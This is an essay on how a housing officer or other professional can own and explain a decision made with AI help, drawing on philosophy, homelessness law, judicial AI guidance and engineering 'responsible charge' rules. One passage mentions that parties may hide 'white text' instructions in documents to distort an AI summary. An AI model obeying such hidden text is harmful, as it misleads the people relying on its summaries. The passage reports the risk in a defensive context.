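# Owning a decision made with AI help, and being able to explain it

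## What it means to own a decision made with AI help

People in many lines of work now make decisions with help from AI systems that summarise documents, draft letters and recommend outcomes. Employers and governments usually tell them that the decision remains theirs. For example, when the UK housing ministry tried out an AI tool with nine English councils, the homelessness officers who used it "remain[ed] responsible" for reviewing, editing and approving everything it produced (MHCLG Digital, *Cutting admin, not corners*, 2026). A rule like this settles who must approve the output, but not how much that person must understand before approving it or what they must be able to tell someone who later asks why they approved it.

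A person owns a judgement when they made it for reasons they understand, accept and can defend, no matter who or what first supplied those reasons. People disagree about how fully a person must meet this standard when an AI has done part of the work.

### The housing case

This case is invented, but the law in it is real. A homeless man of 57 with a history of severe depression applies to an English council for help. His sixty-page file includes a recent letter from his GP and a note from his sister, who visits most Sundays. It also includes a two-year-old report by a psychiatrist who examined him and thought he would relapse without a home, and an opinion from the council's own medical adviser, who has never met him and thinks the condition is manageable. A housing officer must decide whether the man has "priority need".

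An AI system has condensed the file to a single page and recommended refusal. According to the page, the applicant's condition is stable on medication and his sister supports him, so he would cope with homelessness about as well as anybody else. The psychiatrist's report appears only in a list of documents at the bottom. The page is an example of fluent output, which is text that reads as clear, confident and complete whether or not it is right. The officer finds nothing wrong with it and signs the refusal.

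The officer's signature matters because a council owes a long-term housing duty only to someone it is satisfied has a priority need, according to the housing charity Shelter's *Priority need of vulnerable people and people living with them*. Pregnant women and people with children have one automatically. This applicant has one only if he is "vulnerable". Under the government's *Homelessness Code of Guidance*, that means he would, if homeless, be significantly more vulnerable than an ordinary person who became homeless. The officer has to consider whether the applicant risks a harm that the ordinary person does not, and whether that harm would noticeably reduce his ability to deal with being homeless. His sister's help counts against him only if the council is satisfied that she will provide it consistently and predictably.

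The Code describes this as a matter of evaluative judgement. Shelter reports that the Supreme Court ruled out using statistics alone to decide who the ordinary person is, and that another council acted unlawfully when it treated vulnerability as a quantity with a threshold. So the officer cannot look the answer up, and two careful officers might reach different decisions.

The recommendation to refuse goes beyond what the ministry tested in its trial. The tool MHCLG Digital described drafted housing plans, answered questions about a case from existing notes, and helped officers find similar cases.

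### Cause, liability, accountability and answerability

Calling the refusal "the officer's decision" can mean several things, and an argument about AI and responsibility can go wrong early if the meaning shifts.

The officer caused the refusal in the sense that the man would not have received it without her signature. Other people also contributed, including the manager who bought the software and the engineers who built it. Causing an outcome does not make a person morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. An officer misled by a summary is in a partly similar position, but she had the file and could have opened it.

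Liability is the legal duty to put a bad decision right or pay for it, and it need not depend on anyone's state of mind. Here it falls mainly on the council. Under *Chapter 18* of the Code, the housing authority must make the inquiries, decide what duty it owes and notify the applicant in writing. The officer may have to answer to her employer, but the applicant's legal challenge is against the council. The housing solicitor Amandeep Bains accepts that this does not change when staff use AI. In *How AI could rewrite homelessness law*, Bains worries that nobody outside the council will be able to tell whether an AI tool influenced the outcome, so that responsibility for errors becomes obscure in practice even though it remains clear in law.

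Accountability requires somebody who can ask questions. Much of the later literature draws on *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens about European government. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, which can be a person or an organisation, and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, usually in that order. The actor may then face consequences. Bovens insisted on this possibility because without it the actor is merely volunteering information. Transparency alone is not enough for a related reason. If the council published every AI summary it used, a forum would have useful material, but nobody would yet have had to justify anything.

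The housing case has real forums. The applicant has 21 days to ask for a review. If a council officer conducts it, *Chapter 19* of the Code requires that officer to be senior to the original decision-maker and to have taken no part in the decision. The applicant can then appeal to the county court on a point of law, and the court can confirm, quash or vary the decision. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman can investigate how the council made the decision but cannot question the merits of a properly made one. Bovens had ombudsmen in mind when he wrote "consequences" where others wrote "sanctions", because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but still secure redress.

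*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI system cannot be a real actor, even if it writes the explanation for a decision, because it lacks legal personhood. The paper treats AI systems as "proxy actors" only as a way of auditing them. It also observes that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers because it has no access to the process inside the actor. This applies equally to people. A reviewing officer can read the refusal letter and the file but not the first officer's mind, so if the letter is good enough, the first officer may satisfy the forum whatever led her to sign it.

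A person is answerable for a decision when it is appropriate to ask her "why did you decide this?" and she can reply with her reasons. The idea owes much to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who tied responsibility to attitudes that depend on a person's judgement about reasons. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, builds on Scanlon's earlier work, though Scanlon has since loosened the link between moral appraisal and a demand for justification. On Smith's view, being morally responsible for something means being open, in principle, to demands to justify it. It makes sense to ask me to justify what I did, but not my height. It also makes sense to ask me to justify much of what I failed to notice, because what I notice generally reflects what I think matters.

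Philosophers disagree about how answerability relates to blame and punishment. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. Attributability concerns what an action expresses about a person's character. A person is answerable when others can assess the reasons she took to justify the action, and accountable when they can sanction her for flouting the demands of a relationship. Smith replies that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that harsher responses mark more serious failures. On Shoemaker's view, the officer could owe the applicant her reasons without being a fair target for sanction, because sanction has its own conditions. Smith thinks the same condition underlies both, which leaves the questions of how badly she failed and who is in a position to reproach her.

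Smith and Shoemaker also disagree on a point that bears more directly on AI. As Smith reports it, Shoemaker thinks that a demand for reasons is intelligible only if the person is aware of the judgements behind her attitude and endorses them. Smith thinks the person need not have reflected on her reasons, or even remember them, as long as she had some and others can reasonably expect her to defend them. By Smith's standard, an officer who signed because the page looked finished is answerable for her judgement that it was good enough to sign. But the man will ask about his vulnerability, and it is much less clear whether she has any reasons of her own about that.

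These fields use "accountability" and "answerability" in different senses, which can mislead readers. In public administration, "answerability" can mean the first step of accountability, the actor's explanation to the forum, as in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*. In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) surveyed the literature on medical AI and found "accountability" used to mean liability, responsibility, transparency or answerability. The distinction worth keeping is between accountability in Bovens's sense, which is a relation to a forum, and answerability, which is a relation to one's own reasons.

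### Reasons that led to the decision, and reasons that would justify it

Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which favour or justify an action, from motivating reasons, which are the ones someone actually acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses a tax on sugary drinks to show how the two can differ. Such a tax may reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to impose it, but a government might instead impose it because some of its members own shares in a firm that sells low-sugar drinks.

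The officer can end up in the same position without any bad motive. Suppose she signed because the page was tidy and a dozen other cases were waiting. Two weeks later, the applicant's adviser writes to ask why the council discounted the psychiatrist. The officer opens the full file for the first time and sees that the psychiatrist's report is two years old, and that a letter from the GP last month says the applicant is well and managing his own treatment. Those are good grounds for preferring the council's adviser, and she gives them as her reason. They may even justify the refusal, but they played no part in her decision, because she learned of them only after signing. That makes her reply a rationalisation, even if every word of it is true.

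An officer may also sincerely give the reason that led to her decision but be wrong about the facts. She might read the whole file, refuse because of the sister's weekly visits, and learn afterwards that the sister had already arranged to move abroad. Philosophers disagree about whether the officer was justified at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a host who offers guests a cake without knowing that it is poisoned. "Perspectivists" say the host may be justified, given what he knew, while "objectivists" say that only the facts count.

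Even if good reasons for the decision exist, one reason for the applicant to care which ones led to it is that only those show what would have changed it. If the GP's letter had described a man in crisis, an officer who weighed the letter might have decided differently, but an officer who signed the page because it looked finished would have signed it anyway, provided it still recommended refusal. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that moral responsibility requires this kind of responsiveness to reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of their view, a person under hypnosis may not be responsible because he would behave the same way whatever reasons there were. This comparison is not quite fair to the officer who signed without weighing the letter, because if the AI's recommendations follow the evidence closely, her decisions indirectly follow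 it too. Much of the case for relying on AI depends on whether that is good enough.

Looking for better reasons afterwards is legitimate when somebody is deciding again. The reviewing officer does this, and under *Chapter 19* must take account of relevant information that has come in since the original decision. The original officer, however, has to explain what she did. Memory is a poor guide to that, which is a reason to keep a decision record, a note made at the time of deciding that states the evidence, alternatives, uncertainties and reasons.

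### Explaining the AI's output and explaining the decision

Suppose the applicant's adviser asks for an explanation and the council sends one from the software supplier. It lists the passages in the file that most affected the recommendation, chiefly the GP's letter and the medical adviser's opinion. This may be accurate and useful, since the council would want to know if the psychiatrist's report had no influence on the output. But it explains why the system produced its recommendation, while the applicant wants to know why the council thinks he is not vulnerable.

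A rationale that the AI writes for its own output is no substitute either. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the debate about whether such rationales reflect the process that produced the output, and allow that they may be post hoc. The summary's paragraph about stable medication could be a sound argument for refusal even if it poorly describes how the system arrived at it. The officer may adopt the argument if she finds it sound, but she cannot offer it as evidence that she or the machine reasoned that way.

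Homelessness law already expects councils to own decisions they make with human advice. A council must have regard to medical advice, but under the *Homelessness Code of Guidance* it makes the final decision on vulnerability. When accounts of the facts conflict, *Chapter 18* calls for a letter explaining why the council preferred one of them. Shelter describes a case in which a court found an error of law after a council rejected an applicant's medical evidence and relied on its own advisers without explaining why. Pointing to the advisers' disagreement was not enough, and it is hard to see why pointing to software would be.

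Bagave and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about medicine, where methods for explaining AI outputs are a tool for accountability between the people involved but are not enough to settle it. In the housing case, the officer could fully explain the refusal while knowing nothing about how language models work, if she knew the file. Knowledge of the system matters most when she does not know the file, because she is then relying mostly on the system's quality.

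### Ways of relying on a machine

Some terms for how people rely on AI are more critical than others. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what it omits, because of too little checking. The officer who never notices the psychiatrist's report is an example. Cognitive offloading means handing a defined task to a tool while keeping control of the judgement, as the officer would if she had the AI put the medical letters in date order and then read them herself. Cognitive surrender, which Shaw and Nave named and have studied in experiments, means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny.

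Deference means accepting a conclusion because of its source, without weighing the reasons for it. It can be sensible, as when most people defer to a pharmacist about drug interactions. An officer who defers knowingly can at least say that she did. After surrender, she may sincerely report the AI's conclusion as her own, which makes it harder for anyone, including her, to find out what happened.

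### What must the officer be able to say?

On the strictest view, a council officer who refuses an application with AI help must be able to say how she worked out the reasons herself from the evidence in the file. On a more permissive view, the AI may supply the reasons, provided she can say how she checked them against the file and why she accepts them. Others hold that if the system judges such cases more accurately than she does, she need only be able to say why she was right to rely on it. Some would ask her only for an honest account of her own part, because the council that chose the system and set her workload owes the applicant the rest of the explanation.

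## Working out the reasons oneself, or checking and adopting them

Under both the strict view and the more permissive one, the housing officer must have reasons of her own for the refusal. The views differ on whether she must work them out from the evidence herself or may adopt reasons the AI supplied.

### Understanding why

One well-developed philosophical argument for the strict view is about moral questions, not AI. Suppose a friend tells you, without giving a reason, that eating animals is wrong, and you believe her. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls this trusting "pure moral testimony". Hills thinks it is usually less than ideal even if your friend is right, because you would know that eating animals is wrong without understanding why.

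Hills treats understanding why as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a conclusion is true can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can draw the conclusion from the reasons and, given the conclusion, supply the right reasons. They can also do both in a similar but not identical case.

The ability to judge a similar case is the hardest to fake. Suppose the officer refuses because the applicant's sister supports him, and then learns that the sister visits only when she is free. An officer who understood why the support mattered would see that it may no longer count against the applicant, because it is not predictable. An officer who had only accepted the page's conclusion would not know how the news affects the decision. Hills compares these abilities to know-how, which people mostly acquire through practice. If Hills is right, the officer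 has to work with even an excellent explanation from an AI before she understands the reasons.

Hills gives two reasons why understanding matters. It helps a person judge other cases correctly, and it allows her to do the right thing for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but in Hills's view his action lacks moral worth because he does not act for the reasons that make it right.

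Other philosophers dispute this. Hills reports an objection from Markovits, who argues that a patient who takes a medicine on her doctor's advice acts for a good reason, and that acting on moral advice can be similar. Hills answers that the patient still lacks the doctor's expertise. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list of abilities leaves out what people learn from first-hand experience. An officer who had once been homeless might recognise vulnerability without being able to say how. She could count as having understanding on Sliwa's account, but a reviewing officer would still want to hear her reasons, so the abilities Hills lists are closer to what explaining a decision requires.

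Hills's argument supports the strict view less than it first appears to, because she objects to testimony without reasons but not to advice that the recipient assesses critically. *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* (Hills, 2015) describes looking for an explanation "that you yourself can follow and accept or reject". An officer who tested the AI's argument and found it convincing would be doing that. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett) similarly distinguishes users who find an AI's reasons convincing from users who defer to the AI.

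Much of the housing file is also not about morality. Hills accepts that people may trust others about whether animals can suffer, so the officer may presumably trust the GP about whether the man takes his medication. Whether the man is "vulnerable" is an evaluative question, but at least as much a legal and practical one as a moral one.

Hills's account is too demanding in one respect to apply to ownership of a judgement. On her definition, nobody can understand why the man is not vulnerable if he is in fact vulnerable. If owning a judgement also required it to be true, nobody could own a mistaken one.

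### The claim to be heard by the person who decides

A different argument for the strict view concerns the applicant. He put his case to the council, and he may reasonably object if the person who decided it never took it in, even if the result was correct.

A well-known version of this complaint comes from American administrative law. In the 1930s, plaintiffs challenged an order by the US Secretary of Agriculture. They alleged that he had made it without hearing or reading the evidence or considering their arguments, and that he knew about the case only from talking to his department's employees. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Secretary had to answer these allegations, as it recalled in *Morgan v. United States* when the case returned in 1938. LexPlug's case brief on the earlier ruling, also titled *Morgan v. United States*, gives the principle as "he who decides must hear".

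According to PastPaperHero's *Morgan v. United States, 304 U.S. 1 (1938)*, the official may still have subordinates gather evidence and assist him, provided that he genuinely considers the record himself. The brief also describes a procedure that falls short of a full hearing because the government's own advocates privately give the decision-maker proposed findings that the other side cannot examine or contest.

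*Morgan* does not bind English councils, but its private findings resemble the page in the housing case. The applicant knows what he and his doctors told the council. He has never seen the page of reasons for refusing him, so he cannot point out that it leaves out his psychiatrist's evidence. If the officer reads only the page, she sees only the case against him. People who value hearings only because they prevent mistakes will think this matters less as the pages become more accurate, but people who think respect for the applicant requires a hearing will think it matters just as much.

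### Two sets of rules for judges

On 8 October 2025, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales issued new guidance for judges and their staff, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*. Under the guidance, judges "must always read the underlying documents", and AI tools "cannot replace direct judicial engagement with evidence". Judges are personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name.

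The guidance is otherwise fairly permissive. Judges may use AI to summarise long texts if they take care that the summary is accurate, and they do not generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. The guidance advises against using AI for legal analysis because the public chatbots of the time did not reason convincingly. That objection weakens as the models improve, but the duty to read the documents remains. The guidance also warns that a party can hide instructions in a document as "white text", which a computer reads but a person does not see. This is another reason for judges to read the documents themselves, since hidden text could distort an AI's summary without affecting a judge who reads the visible page.

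The High Court of Gujarat, in western India, went much further. Prasad (2026), in *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*, reports that the court released its policy on 4 April 2026. The policy, which TaxGuru has published in full, prohibits using AI to write or substantially compose a judgment, "even if subsequently reviewed by a judge". For judgments, the court therefore rejects the permissive view outright. Judges and staff also may not use AI to summarise testimony, sort evidence or filter it for relevance. An officer who relies on an AI summary of any other document must read the original before acting on the summary.

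Gujarat's judges may still use AI to find precedents, suggest an outline for a judgment and improve its language, provided that the legal analysis remains entirely their own. They may not be able to keep that analysis separate from the AI's help. The policy permits AI help with "statutory interpretation" as research but forbids using AI "directly or indirectly" in applying the law, and a judge who has read a persuasive interpretation of a statute can hardly ignore it when she applies the statute. The court's Chief Justice, Sunita Agarwal, said in May 2026 that the aim was not to prohibit AI but to prevent anything that might erode public trust, LiveLaw reported. This is a third justification for strictness, based on what the public will accept rather than on what the judge understands or the parties are owed.

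Neither set of rules covers a housing officer. If the English rule applied to her, she could use the page but would have to read the documents it was based on. A rule like Gujarat's would probably have prohibited the page altogether, because the page filtered the evidence for relevance and proposed the outcome.

### Adopting reasons that someone else supplied

People who hold the permissive view can point out that institutions already work this way. Law clerks draft opinions that judges revise and sign. Officials send ministers submissions that set out the options and recommend one, and nobody supposes the minister thought of the options. The minister is expected to read the submission, question it where it seems weak, and defend the choice in public. Courts have had to rule on how far a judge may go in adopting another person's text, but few people object to drafting for others.

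In *Accountability, responsibility and GenAI*, published on Digital.govt.nz, the New Zealand government similarly says that public servants using AI should ensure that they "understand, check and agree with the outputs". The requirement to agree is easy to overlook. An officer might understand the page and confirm every fact on it, yet still think the man ought to have priority need. If she signs anyway, she doesn't accept the reasons in the letter. In the guidance's example, an official uses AI to summarise a long public document for a website, and must make sure before publishing the summary that no key context is missing. The missing context in the housing case is the psychiatrist's report.

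The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary similarly holds lawyers responsible for everything they put before a court, and they have a professional obligation to ensure that it is accurate and appropriate. They do not normally have to disclose that they used AI, but a judge may ask them to confirm that they have independently verified any research or citations it produced. A lawyer may therefore use an argument generated by AI, provided that she has checked the basis for it.

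Public officials who skip this step can get into similar trouble. Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* (2026) describes a state tax officer who admitted relying on irrelevant or nonexistent judgments as a result of using AI to draft an order. The court directed the tax authorities to follow their instructions on AI and warned that any breach would be contempt of court.

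Checking that a judgment exists is fairly easy, but somebody has to read it to find out whether it is relevant. The housing officer's problem is harder, because even if every sentence on her page matched a document in the file, the page could still mislead her by what it leaves out.

### Responsible charge

American engineers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades, because they routinely put their professional seal on drawings that other people made. The rule is that a licensed engineer may seal work only if she did it herself or had "responsible charge" of it. NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, publishes model rules for the states. Under NCEES's *Model Rules* (2023), an engineer has responsible charge only if she can document that:

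- the client made the request to her or her firm;
- she supervised the preparation of the documents and had input before they were complete;
- she reviewed the final version; and
- she had the authority to make any necessary changes, and made them.

*Responsible Charge*, in the California Code of Regulations, also requires an engineer who signs a document to be able to answer questions from licensed engineers who are fully competent in the same field. Her answers must be detailed enough "to leave little question" about her technical knowledge of the work. The questions might cover the design criteria, the choice of materials or the economics of alternative solutions. She only has to show that she "made, or reviewed and approved" the decisions and knew enough about the project to do so, not defend them as she would against an opponent.

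The words "reviewed and approved" support the permissive view. An engineer who did not think of a design can pass California's test if she has studied it properly. But the test is harder to pass if she has seen only a finished recommendation. To answer a question about alternative solutions, she needs to know what else was possible, and the final drawings may not show that.

Other engineering bodies are stricter about when the engineer must get involved. The National Society of Professional Engineers' *Responsible Charge* holds that the engineer must be active in the work "from conception to completion", and that reviewing documents after others have prepared them is not enough. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' *21 NCAC 56 .0701* (2023) combines a question test like California's with a duty to examine and direct the work throughout its development. It also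 puts the burden of proof on the engineer, who must keep the records. The Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects' *July Blog 2025* (2025) explains that the state wrote its similar rule to prevent "plan stamping", in which a professional only adds a seal at the end of a project.

Even these stricter bodies do not require the engineer to think of everything herself. NSPE, for example, allows other people to make engineering decisions under her direction. The engineering rules therefore match the permissive view on where reasons may come from, but under most of them a check at the end is not enough.

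Regulators have started to apply the rule to AI. In July 2025, North Carolina's board approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, under which an engineer who uses AI must keep responsible charge "over all aspects of the work". NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025) records that the council adopted a position statement on AI at its annual meeting in August 2025. The statement calls for independent checks of AI outputs and clear documentation of the methods, data sources and assumptions used, but it is not itself law. Idaho sent it to licensed engineers in January 2026, and the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) noted that the state had not adopted it into law or rule.

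The most detailed treatment is NSPE's ethics opinion *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. It concerns "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer whose mentor used to review the drafts but has retired. Engineer A uses AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant, then checks the key facts against journal articles and makes small changes to the wording. Engineer A also uses an unfamiliar AI tool to generate plans for modifying the site's groundwater infrastructure, but gives these only a cursory review. The client finds that the plans contain misaligned dimensions and omit safety features that local regulations require.

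NSPE's ethics board concluded that the report remained under Engineer A's direction and control, and compared the checking to reviewing an intern's draft. It still faulted Engineer A for uploading the client's private information without permission and for leaving out technical citations. It also found that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans. The board wrote that an engineer should set guidelines and constraints for an AI as she would for an intern, then challenge its output and make sure she understands it before accepting it.

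The board quoted NSPE's position that reviewing finished documents is not enough, but that position doesn't easily explain its two conclusions. Engineer A began both tasks in much the same way, gathering the client's information and entering it into the software. The clearest difference was how carefully Engineer A checked the result. In practice, the board seems to have taken the permissive view, accepting thorough checking as ownership of the report, at least where the engineer had chosen the material and refined the prompts.

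### What each view asks of the housing officer

On the strict view, the officer should read the file before she decides, and preferably before she sees the page. She has to work out what to make of a two-year-old prediction of relapse, and whether visits on most Sundays count as consistent and predictable support. Then she can compare her conclusion with the AI's and have the AI tidy up her letter.

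On the permissive view, she may start with the page. She should trace each claim back to a document and look for documents that the page does not use. That search would lead her from the list at the bottom to the psychiatrist. She should also consider what the case for priority need would look like. She cannot trace the claim that the man would cope about as well as anybody else, because no fact in the file settles it. The law requires the council to make that judgement, so she has to decide whether she agrees.

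On either view, a careful officer would read the psychiatrist's report, but one who starts with the page would read the report as a possible objection to a refusal already in front of her. Engineering suggests a compromise, in which she decides what the case depends on before the AI writes anything. She might ask it to set out the medical evidence on both sides and make no recommendation.

Critics of the strict view point out that all professionals depend on other people's work. The officer cannot examine the applicant, so even if she reads the whole file, she is taking the psychiatrist's word for what happened in the consulting room. It seems arbitrary to let her rely on him but not on an AI's summary. The natural reply is that she can depend on others for her premises and still do the reasoning. The psychiatrist gives her evidence, while the summary gives her a conclusion and only the evidence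 the AI selected.

This reply works well for the GP's letter. It works less well for the medical adviser's opinion to the council that the condition is manageable, which is already close to a conclusion. Gathering evidence also can't be fully separated from evaluating it, because anyone who shortens a file has to judge what matters. Hills herself allows that people with poor judgement may do better to follow someone reliable. She cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is sincerely opposed to sexism but bad at recognising it, and so ought to believe the women who point it out to him. The officer may be in Peter's position if the AI is better than she is at recognising vulnerability.

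A more practical weakness of the permissive view is that checking fluent text can become a formality. A signature doesn't show whether the person spent two minutes checking or an hour. Experiments on how people check AI output are relevant to how often this happens. The engineering profession responds by making a token check risky for the person who signs. She has to prove that she was in charge, and a qualified questioner may later expose how little she checked.

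That answer depends on someone asking competent questions. In California, other licensed engineers can ask them. The housing applicant may not know what to ask, and if he does not request a review within 21 days, perhaps nobody will ask anything. A council that wants the permissive view to work would have to question its own officers about a sample of their decisions, including ones that no applicant has challenged.

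### Feeling that the work is one's own

People who use AI have their own sense of which work is theirs. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own and one that did not. In August 2026, 117 people began the survey; 52 completed it, and 64 responses described at least one task. The researchers recruited through their professional networks, social media and university mailing lists, and acknowledge that the sample leans towards highly educated, mid-to-late career white adults who use AI heavily.

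Respondents tended to disown work when they had only approved what the AI suggested. One said, "I reviewed, I looked, I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Respondents felt that work was theirs when they had led it, gone back and forth with the AI, or rewritten the result. Some found that rejecting a bad draft helped them work out what they wanted.

Respondents did not need to be able to do a task without AI to feel that they owned it. Only 42% said they could definitely have done the task they owned without AI, compared with 63% for the task they disowned. Two respondents who could not draw had used AI to illustrate their stories and found it very satisfying. But respondents did disown work they could not understand. One did not understand much of the code an AI had written and did not "even feel responsible for it".

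These findings fit the engineers' distinction between directing work and stamping it, but they are weak evidence that directing the work causes the feeling of ownership. Respondents chose which tasks to describe, and some of the tasks they disowned were chores they had never wanted to do. People may simply take the lead on work they already care about.

Feeling ownership of a decision also does not settle who is answerable for it. The respondent with the code may not feel responsible for it, but if it fails, colleagues are still entitled to ask why it went into use. The housing officer may feel that the refusal was the computer's decision, but the applicant can still ask her why she signed it. A strong feeling of ownership does not show that she has an answer, either. Respondents often disowned AI text because it did not sound like them, and an officer could fix that by rewriting the refusal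 letter in her own words without opening the psychiatrist's report.

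## The case for relying on AI when it is more accurate

The strict and permissive views both require the housing officer to have reasons about the applicant. Someone who cares mainly about correct decisions may question that requirement. If the AI assesses vulnerability more accurately than the officer does, that accuracy is a good reason for her to sign its recommendation. She can understand, accept and defend that reason. On this view, she owns the refusal because she can explain why she trusted the AI.

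### Relying on other people's reasons

Nobody has personally examined the evidence for most of what they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists examples from his own beliefs, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He argues that such beliefs can be rational because a person can have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons for holding them. A patient who finds out that her cardiologist is well trained and well regarded has reason to value the cardiologist's opinion of her heart, even though she has learned nothing new about the heart itself.

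Hardwig argues that deferring to an expert can be rational even for someone who cannot carry out the inquiry, judge the expert's evidence or understand it. If it were irrational, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, which he thinks is absurd. He also thinks that a layperson who insists on deciding for herself will often do worse. She may raise objections, but only people with the expert's training can tell whether they are good.

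Hardwig's main example is a physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then analysed it. Many of the authors could not have said how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence themselves, or only the group as a whole knows them.

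If one of these physicists wondered about a number, they could find a colleague who knew where it came from, but an officer who relies on an AI may have no such colleague. Hardwig himself says that a chain of deference has to end with someone who has the evidence. A good track record shows that an AI's answers are usually right, but it doesn't necessarily show that anyone has good reasons for them.

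### Accuracy without an explanation

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine often manages without that kind of explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they understood how it worked, and by 2019 had used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being certain why it worked. Convincing explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

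London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, careful testing deserves more trust than a plausible explanation. Choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain would leave some patients with missed diagnoses or unnecessary tests. Doctors' reasoning is not always transparent either. When a doctor judges that a patient differs from the people in a clinical trial, nobody else may be able to reconstruct her reasoning.

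London's argument supports using a system only for the task it has been tested on. One of his examples is a system that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The ranking was accurate because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, but using it to decide who could do without intensive care would have been disastrous. Similarly, a housing system that learned from past council decisions might predict very accurately what councils decide but be poor at identifying who is vulnerable.

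A 2025 review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against letting opaque systems act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation. The objection to autonomous systems could also apply to the housing officer's case. If she signs whatever the page recommends, the system is close to acting autonomously, even though each letter carries her name.

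### Letting a recommendation replace one's own weighing

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a reason for an officer persuaded by London not to treat the AI's recommendation as one consideration among several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that Raz was answering the anarchist Robert Paul Wolff, who held that a rational person must always act on her own assessment of right and wrong.

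According to Raz's "normal justification thesis", a person normally has authority over someone who would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following that person's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The directive then replaces her own weighing of the reasons and doesn't count as an additional one, because it is already supposed to reflect them.

Raz thought that expert advice works similarly. *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014) quotes him as saying that benefiting from such advice requires "allowing it to pre-empt my own assessment of the evidence". McMyler doubts that reasons for belief can literally work like this, but the officer also has to decide whether to sign, which is an action.

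Raz claims that a person who follows an authority remains self-reliant, and this is the most useful part of his theory for ownership. Kirby's *The Service Conception* (2017) quotes his explanation that "it is one's own judgment which directs one to recognize the authority of another". Raz makes the same point about following advice and using technical devices. On this account, the officer exercises her judgement when she decides that the system is reliable enough for this kind of case.

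This does not give the AI any right to an officer's obedience. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected to Raz's theory with the example of a financial adviser. A client may do better by following the adviser's instructions, but she does not wrong the adviser by ignoring them. Similarly, an officer who overrides a good system may make a mistake, but the applicant, not the system, has grounds to complain.

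### When overriding pays

Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose the officer is right in 80% of cases and the AI in 90%, there are only two options, and their errors are independent. In 100 typical cases:

- both are right in 72;
- the AI is right and the officer wrong in 18;
- the officer is right and the AI wrong in 8; and
- both are wrong in 2.

They therefore disagree in 26 cases. If the officer always follows the AI, she gets 90 cases right, the 72 they both get right plus the 18 that only the AI gets right. If she always follows her own judgement, she gets 80. If she sides with herself in a random half of the disagreements, she gets 72 plus 13, or 85. This produces five more wrong decisions than always following the AI, though it may feel like a responsible compromise.

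An override improves accuracy when the officer is more likely than not to be right in that particular disagreement. She is right in only 8 of the 26 disagreements overall, so she needs some way to pick out the cases where the AI is wrong. If she overrides it in 10 of them and is right in 6, she gains 6 correct decisions and loses 4, which brings the total to 92.

If their errors are also independent within a given type of case, she should override the AI when she is more accurate on that type. Suppose the AI often misreads handwritten letters, so it is right in only 60% of cases that depend on one, while the officer is still right in 80%. They will disagree in 44 of every 100 such cases, and she will be right in 32 of those. Her confidence is useful only if she tends to be confident in cases like these.

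Raz's advice to let the expert's view replace one's own is too strong for someone who can recognise the exceptions. Critics have asked a related question about rules and authorities, which is how anyone can spot an exception without doing the weighing that the rule was meant to replace. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz's main answer is to override the rule or authority only in clear cases.

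In practice, the officer and the AI are unlikely to make errors independently. For example, both may trust the same misleading letter from a GP. The table keeps the officer's accuracy at 80% and the AI's at 90%, but varies how often they make the same mistake.

| Cases in 100 where both are wrong | Disagreements | AI right when they disagree | Both right when they agree | Most she could get right with perfect overrides |
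|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (independent errors) | 26 | 18 of 26 | 97% | 98 |
| 6 (some shared errors) | 18 | 14 of 18 | 93% | 94 |
| 10 (she shares all the AI's errors) | 10 | 10 of 10 | 89% | 90 |

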